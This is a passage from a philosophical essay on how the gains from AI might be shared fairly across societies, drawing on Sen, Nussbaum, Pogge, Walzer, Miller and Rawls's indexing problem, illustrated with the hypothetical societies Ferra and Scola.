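People may also need different goods because of what their neighbours have. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, takes an example from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith wrote that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of the Europe of his day a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The labourer needs the shirt to go out without shame, which a Roman could do without one.

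Sen used the example to sort out a dispute about poverty in rich countries. Some researchers had measured poverty against a fixed standard of basic needs, by which it fell among working-class people in York from 31 per cent in 1936 to under 3 per cent in 1951. Others, including the sociologist Peter Townsend, thought this far too optimistic and measured poverty by comparing people with the society around them. But a purely relative measure can fail badly. Hunger was so widespread in the Dutch famine of 1944–45 that comparing the poor with everyone else may not have revealed it.

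On Sen's view, poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities and often relative in terms of goods. The labourer without a shirt is unable to do something, as well as having less than his neighbours, and what he needs in order to do it depends on them. Sen takes a more recent example from his colleague Theo Cooper, who suggested that a child in Western Europe might not be able to follow lessons without a television at home. A child in Tanzania also needs to be able to get an education, but could do so without a television because the schools there did not assume that pupils had one.

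Like the shirt, AI may become a necessity in some societies but not in others. Someone without a model may struggle to get an interview if most applicants use one to write their job applications, but would not need one if nobody else did. A fund could therefore measure every society against the same list of capabilities, such as being able to compete for a job, and let the goods needed for each one vary from place to place. This would not require Ferra and Scola to want the same things from AI.

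Economists have tried something similar with poverty lines. A World Bank article explains that Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon drew one line for physical survival and another for social inclusion, and counted people as poor if they fell below either. They set the inclusion line at a fixed share of average income, which implies that inclusion costs next to nothing in a very poor country. The article corrects this by noting that the things inclusion requires, such as a linen shirt, cost something everywhere. This sort of calculation is feasible with only two capabilities, each tied to a sum of money, but would be much harder with ten.

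The shirt example also complicates sharing across borders. As rich societies adopt AI, taking part in those societies becomes more expensive, so a poor person in a rich city may need a costlier package than a villager elsewhere. A fund that tried to give everyone the same ability to take part could end up sending much of its money to rich countries. Sen notes that the cost of nutrition and some other physical needs varies much less between societies, and that these needs are most pressing in poor communities. A fund that prioritized them would mostly help poorer people, but it would be judging which capabilities come first.

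Some local standards may not deserve support. Families may feel shame unless they hold a lavish wedding, but few of us would want an AI fund to pay for it. Someone has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Sen said in 1979 that any application of his idea would be "rather culture-dependent", especially in the weights given to different capabilities. Ferra and Scola could agree on a list of capabilities and still weigh industry and family life as differently as before.

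### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that the capability approach needs a definite list if we are to use it as a theory of justice. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that such a life requires ten "Central Capabilities":

1. Life: being able to live to the end of a life of normal length.
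2. Bodily health, including good nourishment and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, which require education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and form attachments.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
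7. Affiliation: living with others, and having them treat one as a person of equal worth.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

In Nussbaum's view, a just society brings every citizen above a threshold in all ten capabilities. It cannot make up for a lack of one with more of another, or with money. When two capabilities conflict, any choice wrongs somebody, and she thinks governments should look for a way to remove the conflict. Her example is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because they need the children's wages. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more than the lost wages.

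She also distinguishes "internal" capabilities, such as skills and confidence, from "combined" capabilities, which are these together with the conditions for using them. A course on AI tools might give a woman the internal capability to run an online business. But if the law stops her from opening a bank account, she still lacks the combined capability, which is the kind Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee.

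In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus and expects people with different beliefs to accept the list. People can treat it as a "module" and attach it to their own religion or philosophy, because she offers it for political purposes only and does not rest it on any view of the ultimate meaning of life. It also helps that the list covers what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. For example, the American Amish believe they should not take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their faith, but they can support everyone's right to vote.

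Nussbaum also leaves room for local variation. The items on her list are abstract, and each nation specifies them and sets the thresholds through its own constitution and politics, within limits. Given its history, Germany may reasonably restrict some speech that the United States protects. Nussbaum separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She thinks it is a valid basis for persuasion everywhere, but she would allow sanctions or military force only against grave crimes against humanity.

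It is less clear how this division of labour would work for the whole world. Nussbaum acknowledges that no world government exists to specify the capabilities. She also asks whether the threshold should be the same in every nation. A lower threshold in poor countries seems disrespectful to people who happen to be born there. A single threshold would require rich countries to pay for some of what poor countries owe their citizens, and might deny those countries a say over what the items mean. *Creating Capabilities* leaves the question open. Elsewhere she argues that we should begin with every person's entitlement to a decent minimum and work back to the duties of nations, companies and international bodies.

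The threshold is perhaps the most useful part of this theory for benefit sharing. If everyone in Ferra and Scola is above it, the fund does not have to decide which society gained more. Rawls's duty to assist burdened peoples also has a cut-off, but it applies to a society's institutions, whereas Nussbaum's applies to individuals. Under Nussbaum's theory, a village that gains nothing from its country's new data centre therefore still has a claim.

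### Who should write the list

Sen has repeatedly declined to endorse a list of this kind. He willingly names capabilities that matter for a particular purpose, and health, schooling and political participation recur throughout his work. But he opposes a single list that theorists fix in advance for all societies, for two reasons. The right items and weights depend on what people use the list for, and a list derived entirely from theory leaves the public nothing to decide. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warns against building "a mausoleum" for a final list that could not change as people came to understand more.

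Nussbaum answers that a theory of justice cannot simply favour freedom, because freedoms conflict. An employer's freedom to discriminate by race, for example, limits other people's freedom to work. She reports that Sen replied in a 2001 public discussion that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, much like physical strength. This does not satisfy her, because she considers some freedoms unjust by definition. She also sees a danger in leaving each nation to write its own list, because many traditions have treated women's inferior status as just.

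Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen cannot avoid taking a stand on what is valuable either, because he assumes that public deliberation is valuable and did not reach that assumption through public deliberation. Sen's procedure is therefore not neutral, though a procedure can commit its users to far fewer values than a list of ten capabilities does.

Other critics doubt Nussbaum's authority to write the list. The philosopher Alison Jaggar objects to how Nussbaum justifies it. Nussbaum tests her ideas against people's considered judgments, and has drawn on conversations with poor women in India. But she does not simply count opinions, because deprivation can distort what people want. Jaggar argues that this leaves Nussbaum to decide which judgments are well informed and which are distorted, and that Nussbaum pays too little attention to the inequality between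 herself, a prominent American academic, and the women she consults. If a woman in Gujarat disagrees with an item, Nussbaum decides whether to revise the list or conclude that the woman has adapted to injustice.

Jaggar's objection seems a serious problem for a list that is supposed to earn the agreement of people in every culture, even though it does not show that any item is wrong. Nussbaum could reply that the quality of an argument does not depend on who makes it. The political philosopher Susan Okin raised a related worry about the list's contents, which she thought reflected the outlook of educated Western liberals.

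Sen and Nussbaum agree more than this dispute suggests. Nussbaum has revised her list and calls it open-ended, and Sen would be unlikely to accept a list that left out health. They disagree mostly about whether philosophers should propose a full list to all nations before those nations have debated it. An AI fund has a practical reason to side with Nussbaum, because it must decide what data to collect before it can judge results.

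Public reasoning is also weakest at the global level, where governments would do most of the talking. A government that neglects girls' schooling could argue for leaving it off the list. But if AI companies and a few rich countries wrote the list themselves, Jaggar's objection would apply even more strongly. A fund's best option is probably to start with a short provisional list, protect a few items from removal, and give people like the farmer some way to change the rest. This would not fully satisfy either philosopher.

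### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge's *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* defends the view that justice should compare the resources people have, partly because the public should be able to check the measure used. Citizens and officials can look up incomes, legal rights and school places. To compare capabilities, they would have to know how well each person turns each good into abilities and how much each ability counts.

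Pogge also argues that resource theorists can deal with much of what troubles Sen. If women get less out of the same income because employers discriminate and the streets are unsafe, their society is giving them worse opportunities and less security. A suitably broad list of resources includes both, so nobody has to measure women's capabilities to see the injustice. The same goes for the farmer's electricity, her missing schooling and the poor model. If she lost her sight because her country could not provide a cheap operation, she lacked medical care, which is also a resource.

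The disagreement is mainly about natural differences that no institution caused. Pogge thinks resource theorists can regard these as horizontal, meaning that nobody has to rank them, just as nobody has to rank eye colours. A capability theorist who wants to compensate people for poor natural endowments has to treat the differences as vertical and say that some people's endowments are worse overall. Pogge finds this demeaning, because a disabled person who asks for help would have to claim it on the ground that she is deficient, and officials would have to agree.

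Capability theorists, including Anderson, reply that the complaint can be about the surroundings. A wheelchair user who faces a flight of stairs can object that the architect designed the building for other people, without saying that her body is inferior. This fits well with Nussbaum's combined capabilities, which depend on a person's environment as much as on the person. If the fund offers a service that works only through text, the farmer can object to the service. The fund can then add speech for everyone, so she doesn't have to fill in a form about her eyesight.

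This reply works less well when changing the surroundings is not enough. Some people need a full-time carer or a larger income, and somebody has to establish who they are. Nussbaum accepts that people who need more help to reach the threshold should get more, and she bases this on their equal dignity. That seems better than ignoring a need for fear of insulting the person who has it, although officials can administer the help in humiliating ways.

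Capability theorists have to rely on indirect evidence to measure capabilities. Nussbaum infers from high turnout in Gujarat that people there are able to vote, while noting that someone who stays at home may be just as able. Sen suggested adjusting incomes for what people can do with them, and admitted that this would be hard in practice. A fund could borrow the idea by giving larger allowances, or different equipment, to regions with frequent power cuts or poorly supported languages. It would need only public statistics, not examinations of individuals. This scheme would miss people whose needs are unusual for their region, but it would still do much better than an equal allowance of 40 requests each. Pogge could accept most of it, since it still distributes resources.

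### Capability accounts of AI

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply Nussbaum's list to AI in low- and middle-income countries, covering the whole supply chain as well as the finished products. Mining for the metals in AI hardware can damage farms, forests and fisheries, which threatens life and bodily health. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual material to make ChatGPT safer, and Sahebi and Formosa think trauma from such work can harm people's emotions and relationships. Facial recognition can make people afraid to move about, which affects bodily integrity. They also cite 2023 tests in which ChatGPT did worse in languages with little text online, and connect this to the capability for thought.

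They conclude that AI puts "downward pressure" on people who may already be near or below the thresholds. This approach is valuable because it counts burdens as well as benefits. A fund that counted only users or compute could credit a mining town with free access to a chatbot without recording that the town's water was poisoned.

But Sahebi and Formosa show whether AI tends to expand or reduce people's capabilities without showing by how much. They acknowledge that thresholds are hard to determine, that their analysis covers only a few of AI's benefits and harms, and that some of the harms, such as those from mining, also come from making phones and fridges. We cannot tell from their analysis whether a town loses more health to a mine than it gains from an AI-assisted clinic, or which of two countries has done worse. They recommend "capability impact assessments" before anyone deploys AI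 in areas such as healthcare, education and employment. These assessments would still need indicators and a way to set the thresholds.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, come somewhat closer to a method. They write mostly for designers of AI tools, and their main case is medicine. They consider a tool ethically controversial when it harms central capabilities, and they propose checking for such harm by examining the conversion factors on which the tool's benefits depend. Their example is a bicycle, which greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, but does much less for someone in a desert. A designer who examined the farmer's situation in this way would quickly find the power cuts, the language problem and the need for speech.

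Ratti and Graves also discuss how a technology can change people's understanding of a capability, as social media has changed ideas of friendship. This could complicate long-term comparisons. If AI tutors change what people in Ferra count as a good education, an auditor who returns after five years may no longer be measuring what the first audit measured, or what people in Scola mean by a good education.

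Neither paper provides a usable measure of shares, and neither was written to provide one. Ratti and Graves offer questions to ask about one tool at a time, and they too find Nussbaum's threshold unclear. A fund could still build a measure from the two papers. For each capability, it would choose an observable indicator and a minimum, then count the people who fall short before and after a scheme. For health, it might count people who cannot get medical advice within a day in a language they understand. Officials could compare Kenya with Peru on that indicator even if people got the advice from a nurse in one country and by phone in the other.

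Such counts would suit a guaranteed minimum, and the fund would not have to weigh health against schooling as long as it could afford both. But suppose one country has a million people below the minimum for health, another has a million below the minimum for education, and the fund can pay for only one programme. The United Nations' Human Development Index avoids this problem by combining health, education and income into a single number. Nussbaum thinks that putting her ten capabilities on one numerical scale would distort them, so officials using her list would still have to argue about which million people to help first.

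## The argument that goods mean different things in different societies

Some philosophers doubt that societies even agree that health and education are separate goods. They think people learn from their own society what a good is and how to share it. If they are right, a fund that compares schooling in Ferra with schooling in Scola may be comparing two different things with the same name.

### Walzer on the meaning of goods

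The American political theorist Michael Walzer made the best-known case that goods mean different things in different societies in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Bread, for example, can be food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a means of hospitality. Walzer argued that if the gods demanded that people burn their bread instead of eating it, it would be far from clear which use mattered more. He concluded that no single set of basic goods fits every society, or at least that any such set would be too abstract to help much in deciding how to distribute particular goods.

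Walzer argues that what a good means to people also determines how they should distribute it. If they understand medicine as the treatment of illness, they should give it to the sick, whether or not the sick can pay. These meanings change over time. Medieval Christians provided the cure of souls communally, through churches and priests, and mostly left the cure of bodies to private means. Modern Europeans do the opposite. Walzer thinks each arrangement made sense to the people living under it, because each society communally provided what its members thought they most needed.

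In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Walzer compared interpreting what goods mean to a society to interpreting the law, except that a society has no constitution or binding precedents for its goods, only a history, institutions and practices. Goods have "no abstract or general character", he wrote, or none that helps to decide who should get how much. In his review of the book for the same magazine, Ronald Dworkin explained that philosophers such as Rawls want a general formula so that they can test a society's conventions against it, whereas an account of what goods mean to the society's members may only elaborate those conventions.

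Suppose a country's customs reserve higher learning for boys. Its government could give all its AI tutors to boys and call the result just by local meanings. Walzer accepts consequences of this kind. Armstrong (2011) reports in *Shared understandings, collective autonomy, and global equality* that Walzer concedes that justice will support inequality where meanings are "integrated and hierarchical". Walzer adds that critics can usually find grounds for objection in their own culture, because elites tend to promise more equality than they deliver. This could help the girls, but only if they have been promised some equality.

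*Local Justice*, a review in the London Review of Books, points out that Walzer's thesis is limited to distributive justice. He denies that principles of distributive justice can apply to a society that rejects them, but he does not deny that other moral principles could. Walzer (1989), in *Nation and Universe*, distinguishes two kinds of universalism. Armstrong explains the "covering-law" kind as the view that one moral law applies to everyone, whatever they believe. Walzer prefers "reiterative" universalism, in which the universal part of morality is whatever different societies turn out to share. He expects this overlap to be "thin". It includes human rights and rules against murder, deception and cruelty, but it lacks the "thick" understandings that people would need to divide income, schooling or AI.

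### Miller's metric problem

Walzer wrote mainly about how a society should distribute goods among its own members. The Oxford political theorist David Miller used Walzer's idea to object to comparing people's shares across borders. *Against Global Egalitarianism* (Miller 2005) examines global equality of opportunity, the principle that people with similar talent and motivation should have the same life chances wherever they are born. Darrel Moellendorf, who defends the principle, had written that under it a child from rural Mozambique would be statistically as likely as the child of a top executive at a Swiss bank to end up in that executive's job.

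Miller first considers whether this means the two children must have identical opportunities, which he thinks would be too strong. Some posts, such as President of the United States, are open only to members of a particular society, and the Mozambican child would be at a disadvantage in Zurich because they would speak less German. Unless we imagine a borderless world in which everyone speaks Esperanto, the children's opportunities can be equivalent but not identical. For example, the Mozambican child might have the same chance as the other child of running a bank somewhere, perhaps in Mozambique, for the same pay.

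To call two sets of opportunities equivalent, we need a metric, which can be fine-grained or broad. "Chance to head a Swiss bank" is too fine-grained, because lacking that chance does the child no real harm if she has a better chance than the Swiss child of heading a Mozambican bank. "Chance to head a national bank" works better. But Miller thinks that broadening the metric further leads to disagreement, and he illustrates this with two villages.

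Suppose village A has a football pitch and village B has a tennis court. Most of us would say that they are equally well supplied with sporting facilities, and that B has no complaint about its lack of football. But if A has a school and no church, and B has a church and no school, hardly anyone would call the villages equal. Miller calls it sophistry to invent a metric, such as "access to enlightenment", by which each village has one unit. Villagers who care more about the church would also reject the metric, because they would not think a school made up for having nowhere to worship.

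Miller argues that we rely on cultural understandings to judge which goods can replace each other. Within a country, people treat education, health care, personal security and mobility as separate goods and want equality in each. They do not mind if one school teaches Russian and another Italian, or if some people get underground trains and others rural buses. But they would object strongly if a minister said that good schools made up for bad hospitals.

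Miller argues that we cannot rely on a common set of understandings across countries. Suppose Icelanders have better educational opportunities and the Portuguese have better beaches and swimming pools. We can say that Iceland is ahead on education and Portugal on leisure, but he doubts that anything entitles us to combine the two and say who is better off overall. Even education alone may take such different forms that we cannot tell which child has more of it.

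He stresses that the problem is not technical, so better statistics would not solve it. For example, parents in Ferra count an hour with a good AI tutor as an hour of schooling. People in Scola think education has to pass between a teacher and a pupil, and they class the tutor with television. An auditor could record every minute the children spend with the tutor and still not know whether Scola's children had received any more education.

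Prices would not solve this problem either. Siyang Liu's doctoral dissertation at Durham University describes Miller's later criticism of the philosopher Hillel Steiner's proposal to tax countries on the value of their natural resources and share out the revenue. Miller replied that the value of a site depends on local property rules, the skills and tastes of the people who might use it, and its surroundings. The tax would therefore fall partly on a nation's values and choices. The price of a data centre also depends on local privacy law and demand, as well as on the machines inside it.

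### Gaps that nobody disputes

Defenders of global equality may reply that they are worried about gaps too large for any reasonable person to dispute, rather than differences like those between Iceland and Portugal, and that standard measures such as life expectancy and literacy are enough to show these gaps. Theorists say that one country dominates another when it is ahead on some dimensions and behind on none. Miller grants that a typical citizen of Niger may have strictly fewer opportunities than a typical citizen of France in this sense, since Niger is ahead on no basic dimension, but he has two answers to the reply.

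We can recognise the worst inequalities, such as the one between Niger and France, without being able to say what equality would be. But we cannot make such judgments about most pairs of countries, especially two rich countries or two poor ones. This is a serious difficulty for an AI fund, which would rarely have to choose between a rich country and a poor one. It would more often choose between two poor countries, one with better clinics and the other with better schools.

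His other answer is that people can agree Niger's situation is unjust but disagree about why. Some may object to the inequality itself, and others to the fact that people in Niger lack things everyone should have. To see which matters more to us, we could imagine that everyone in Niger had good health care, good schools and a comfortable income, while France became several times richer. Someone who no longer sees an injustice in that case was probably objecting to deprivation rather than inequality.

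Armstrong asks how much more refined a metric we need before we start to reduce global inequality. He also notes that Walzer, whom Miller cites as an inspiration, later called greater equality between individuals worldwide a desirable goal. Walzer hoped to reach it mainly by strengthening weak states, and thought a small tax on natural resources, as Pogge had proposed, might help pay for this. Walzer did not explain how this goal fits with his claim that goods have no common meaning. Armstrong suggests several explanations, including that Walzer had only basic resources or capabilities in mind, or that he was relying on an unstated standard such as equal welfare, to which different goods contribute in different places.

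Walzer's change of emphasis does not refute Miller, but it suggests that it is hard to look at the world's inequalities and insist that nobody can compare them. Armstrong's question also matters in practice, because a fund with a limited budget would probably run out of money long before it had closed all the undisputed gaps.

### Whether countries share understandings that the world lacks

Barry and Valentini (2009), in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, set a useful test for arguments that equality matters within countries but not between them. Anyone who argues this way must show that justice demands equality only where some factor is present, and that this factor is missing, or much weaker, globally. Barry and Valentini examine seven candidates, including shared social meanings, and find that none of them conclusively refutes global egalitarianism, separately or together.

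Critics of Miller have attacked both parts of his case. Daniel Weinstock, whom Liu quotes, questions whether countries really have shared understandings. He describes how whole ways of life in Canada have grown up around fishing in Newfoundland, farming on the prairies and logging in British Columbia. For people in these places, the fish or the timber has a symbolic value that money cannot fully express, while people in Canadian cities see it quite differently. If Canadians can share a welfare state despite this, it is not obvious why disagreement should prevent sharing between countries. Liu replies that Weinstock shows only that countries contain some diversity, not that they contain as much as the world does.

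Holtug (2011), in *The cosmopolitan strikes back*, also disputes Miller's claim that no culturally neutral currency exists. In his reply, which Saylor Academy has republished as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller accepts that multicultural countries face a version of the problem, but says their citizens do not need to agree on the relative value of every good. They need many smaller agreements, such as on what counts as merit in hiring, or whether homeopathy and cosmetic surgery count as health care. They must also decide, through politics, how much of national income goes to health, education and private spending.

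This is a sensible description of how countries work, but it weakens the contrast between a country and the world. If small agreements and a political process are enough, an international AI fund might manage with them too. Its members would have to agree on whether a medical chatbot counts as health care and bargain over how to divide the budget between clinics and schools, but they would not have to agree on the meaning of a good life. Liu, who thinks the metric problem is real, argues that shared understandings within countries are partly a product of democratic debate, and that global institutions could develop some over the long term. Erin Kelly, in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, similarly criticises Walzer for overlooking the possibility that societies could construct minimum standards of justice together.

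Miller could object that a bargain between governments is not a shared understanding, and that the stronger governments would get most of what they wanted. That risk is real, but it also exists in national politics, where people often accept budgets they consider unfair because they expect another chance to change them. The risk in a fund would depend largely on whether its poorer members had enough votes to influence decisions.

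### Measures that might not depend on culture

Other critics think we can compare opportunities without a shared culture. Simon Caney proposed that people of equal ability and motivation should have equal opportunities to reach an equal number of positions with "a commensurate standard of living". Miller finds this too narrow, because it covers only jobs, and too vague about what a standard of living includes. If it means salary adjusted for local prices, it leaves out most of what people in Scola care about. If it includes everything else that makes up a life, somebody has to weigh the parts against each other, which was the original problem.

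Armstrong reports that Caney later separated how hard it is to spell out the ideal of equal opportunity in practice from whether the ideal is desirable. This would be a good answer if Miller were complaining about missing data. But Miller claims that we do not know what equal opportunity means across cultures, and we can hardly judge whether an ideal is desirable before we know what it is.

Moellendorf (2006), in *Equality of Opportunity Globalized?*, denies that an account of equal opportunities must rest on national cultural understandings. He derives a revised version of his equal opportunity principle from equal respect for everyone's autonomy. On that basis, we could presumably ask how much each opportunity helps people to direct their own lives, regardless of how others in their society value it. Knight (2012), in *In Defence of Global Egalitarianism*, objects more generally that Miller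 assumes only cultural understandings can legitimately identify what counts as an advantage. Global egalitarians almost always reject that assumption, so an argument that depends on it is unlikely to persuade them.

Miller's village example partly supports Knight. Football and tennis both provide exercise, play and company, so one can replace the other. A school teaches children to read, which a church usually does not, and a child who cannot read has fewer options in both Mozambique and Switzerland. We can therefore explain our different reactions by what the facilities do for people. Nussbaum might say that the pitch and the court serve the same capability while the school and the church serve different ones. But this only shows that schools and churches are different goods, and we still face Miller's problem when we ask which village is better off.

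Knight (2011), in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, argues that unequal levels of advantage are unjust but unequal treatment is not unjust in itself, so giving more to people with greater needs does not breach equality. This repairs a weakness in the case for global equality. But Knight adopts Miller's definition of advantage as "some neutral currency" in which to state the principle, and he too does not say what the currency is.

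Holtug suggests using welfare as the common measure, which societies could share even if they disagreed about how much schools or churches contribute to it. Miller replies that conceptions of welfare also vary. He cites a 2007 Pew survey in which 76 per cent of Mexicans and 65 per cent of Americans reported high satisfaction with their lives, although American incomes were about four times higher. If welfare is satisfaction, the survey, taken at face value, gives no reason to transfer anything to Mexico. If welfare is a list of objective components, someone has to weight them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an index with 11 components and leaves the weights to each user.

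Power may be a more promising candidate. Liu describes a proposal by the political theorist Lea Ypi to look for "positional" goods, whose value to a person depends on how much other people have. Power is one such good, and it matters to societies with very different aims. An AI model that finds security flaws is a weak defence for a country whose rivals have a much better model, whether the country wants to protect its factories or its monasteries. Miller himself objects to large inequalities of power, because richer parties can more easily walk away from a deal and so can dictate its terms. Measuring power would suit Hoitink's aim of reducing domination between peoples, but it would reveal little about whether children in either country had learned to read.

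### Respect and relationships

A fund can deliver schooling, even if people disagree about its value, but it cannot deliver respect in measured amounts. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that the language of distribution suits things people can own, such as income, but is misleading when applied to rights, opportunities and self-respect. A right is a rule about how people may treat each other, and giving it to one person does not require taking it from another. Young also thought that theorists who concentrate on who gets what tend to neglect who makes the decisions and whose way of life is treated as normal. People in a country with plenty of free AI could object on both counts if foreign engineers decided what the models may discuss and the models corrected the country's main dialect as if it were misspelled.

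The philosopher Nancy Fraser offers a way to identify such wrongs without asking how anyone feels. *Rethinking Recognition* (2000) argues that people should be able to take part in social life as peers, and that laws, welfare rules and policing can prevent this by marking some of them as inferior. An auditor can examine those rules. Elsewhere Fraser gives the example of a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop. A higher salary would not solve his problem, so Fraser treats recognition and the distribution of wealth as separate requirements.

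Walzer expects more from material improvements. Armstrong describes Walzer's "meat-and-potatoes" multiculturalism, in which groups gain respect mostly by gaining security, resources and stable institutions. This may well be true of countries, since AI companies would probably listen more to a government with its own engineers and a large market. Fraser's example of the banker shows that individuals can gain materially and still not be respected.

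Relationships are even harder to divide into shares. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells a disciple that people now take filial piety to mean feeding their parents, but that they feed their dogs and horses too, and without reverence he sees no difference. Suppose a fund pays for AI systems that keep old people company, order their meals and remind them to take their pills. An index of care would go up, but someone who agrees with Confucius might think the parents were worse off if their children visited less, and would not accept more hours of automated care as compensation.

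Desmond Tutu's *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) explains the southern African idea of *ubuntu*, that a person is a person through other people. Tutu calls social harmony the greatest good and writes that the humiliation of some people diminishes others. This harmony belongs to a whole community. A village can have more of it than it used to, but it makes little sense to measure how much each villager has.

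These texts suggest that a fund should treat some goods as limits on how it operates rather than as benefits it distributes. For example, it could let communities correct how a model portrays them, and refuse services that replace human care, without counting either as part of anyone's share. The texts do not show that whole societies have incompatible values, since many people in China and South Africa would disagree with them and many in Norway would agree. They also do not show that relationships cannot be put on a list, since affiliation is one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities.

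Miller doubts that equal status matters much between countries, because people mostly compare themselves with those around them. He imagines a world in which people take pride in how well their society meets its own standards, materialistic or otherwise. This picture is attractive but becomes less realistic if workers in Ferra and Scola apply to the same online employers and the same model ranks their applications.

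### A minimum of human rights

Miller's alternative to global equality starts from human needs. In his reply to Holtug, he says that people in different cultures agree well enough on what makes a life recognisably human to list those needs and base basic human rights on them. His theory also forbids exploiting vulnerable communities and requires that every community have the opportunity to govern itself and pursue justice at home.

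Like Nussbaum's thresholds, a minimum of this kind avoids much of the metric problem. Iceland and Portugal would both meet it, so no further comparison would be needed.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a need. Liu borrows an example from the philosopher Cécile Fabre, in which a wandering religious ascetic lives in a very secular society. He would rather have money to print religious tracts than a home, and the tracts would cost no more. On Miller's view, he has only a strong preference, which cannot support a claim of need. The ascetic could reasonably answer that he is in the same position as the villagers who wanted a church, and that the majority has called its own priority a need. Fabre concludes that needs cannot depend on what a majority thinks. Liu is confident of agreement only on a bare physical minimum, and thinks that what a decent life requires beyond that depends on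 the society, as with Adam Smith's linen shirt.

New technology makes it harder to set the minimum for a decent life. Holtug imagines that one society discovers vitamins that let people live for 400 years and refuses to share them, although it easily could. Everyone else already has a decent life of normal length, so the refusal seems permissible under a theory based on a minimum. Miller replies that the discovery would change our idea of a human life, and therefore of a decent life, both inside and outside that society. The minimum would rise, and the refusal could then be unjust.

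AI could test this reply. If people in rich countries routinely lived to 120 thanks to AI-designed medicines, Miller would presumably have to say that a decent life everywhere now included those medicines. His minimum would then rise because of what the rich have, so it is more like a comparative standard than it first seems. It would not rise with every new luxury, but people could disagree for years about whether an AI tutor was a luxury. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar, reviewing the book in which Miller developed his theory, asks why we should stop at basic human rights if equal human need could also support a duty to promote equality.

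### The right to share in science

One human right already deals with technology directly. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration, none voted against and eight abstained, but much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. A 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, made this a legal right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. More than 170 states, including China, have joined the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

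In 2020 the United Nations committee that monitors the covenant explained that these benefits include knowledge and products such as vaccines and fertilisers. It said states should at least ensure access to the applications of science that are critical to health and other social rights. An AI system that diagnoses tuberculosis where there are no doctors would be a strong candidate, unlike one that writes advertisements. Article 27 also protects authors' interests in their scientific and artistic work, but the committee reads this as a right of human creators, not companies, so an AI developer could not easily use it to justify keeping all the gains.

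This right is broader than a right to subsistence, because people can have enough to eat and still have a claim under it. It also expands as science advances, even if the idea of a human life stays the same. But to "share in" something can mean taking part in it or receiving a fair portion of it, and the article does not specify how large a portion would be fair. A country whose people could use last year's models for free might be sharing in scientific advancement, and so might a country with ten times as much access. The right gives both countries a claim, but it does not resolve Miller's problem of how to compare their shares.

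How much this matters depends on the size of AI's gains. Giving another $3 a day to the tenth of the world's people who now live on less than that would cost roughly $900 billion a year, measured in purchasing power. If AI added $5 trillion a year to the world's income, more than $4 trillion would remain. Health care and schooling would use some of it, but a minimum doesn't specify how to divide the rest.

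Miller would allow large inequalities in what remains, as long as nobody used the wealth to exploit or dominate others. But he also wants countries to cooperate on fair terms, which he says requires them to "stand to gain or lose roughly the same amount" when cooperation succeeds or fails. Ferra and Scola would need some way to compare Ferra's gains in industry with Scola's in schooling and family life to tell whether an AI treaty met that condition. So even a theory that rejects global equality seems to require rough comparisons above the minimum.

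## What formal proofs show about ranking shares across societies

To rank people's shares using a list of goods, someone has to decide how much of one good makes up for less of another, as with Ferra and Scola. Economists call this the indexing problem. Since the 1970s, economists and philosophers have proved several results about it, and most are discouraging for anyone who wants a single ranking to cover societies with different values.

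### The gap in Rawls's theory

Rawls needs an index of primary goods because the difference principle requires us to identify the least advantaged people. In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013) explains the difficulty using the representatives who choose principles behind the veil of ignorance. They would always choose a principle that promised them at least as much of every primary good and more of one. But if one principle promised more opportunity and another more wealth, they would need an index to choose between them, and Rawls admits that we have to rely partly on intuition here.

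The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, doubted that primary goods solve the problem they were meant to solve. They let Rawls ignore differences in taste, so someone content with water and soy flour counts as no better off than someone with the same income who is desperate without fine claret. But Arrow pointed out that a person with haemophilia needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. It seems wrong to call this person as well off as a healthy person with the same income. Rawls could add health to the list, but he would then have to decide how much wealth makes up for poor health, and people disagree about that.

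Arrow concluded that combining several primary goods into one measure is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, the problem Rawls wanted to avoid. The difficulty disappears if there is only one good, but then utilitarians could avoid comparing satisfaction in the same way.

Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, agreed that Rawls gave no adequate directions for building the index. He proposed a version of the difference principle that uses a partial ordering of people's prospects, which leaves some pairs uncompared. The few indexes consistent with Rawls's own argument are very simple and give some goods a vastly larger role than others. This might be acceptable for liberty, which Rawls ranks first, but it is hard to see why income should matter vastly more than positions of authority, or the reverse.

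### A circle of four judgments

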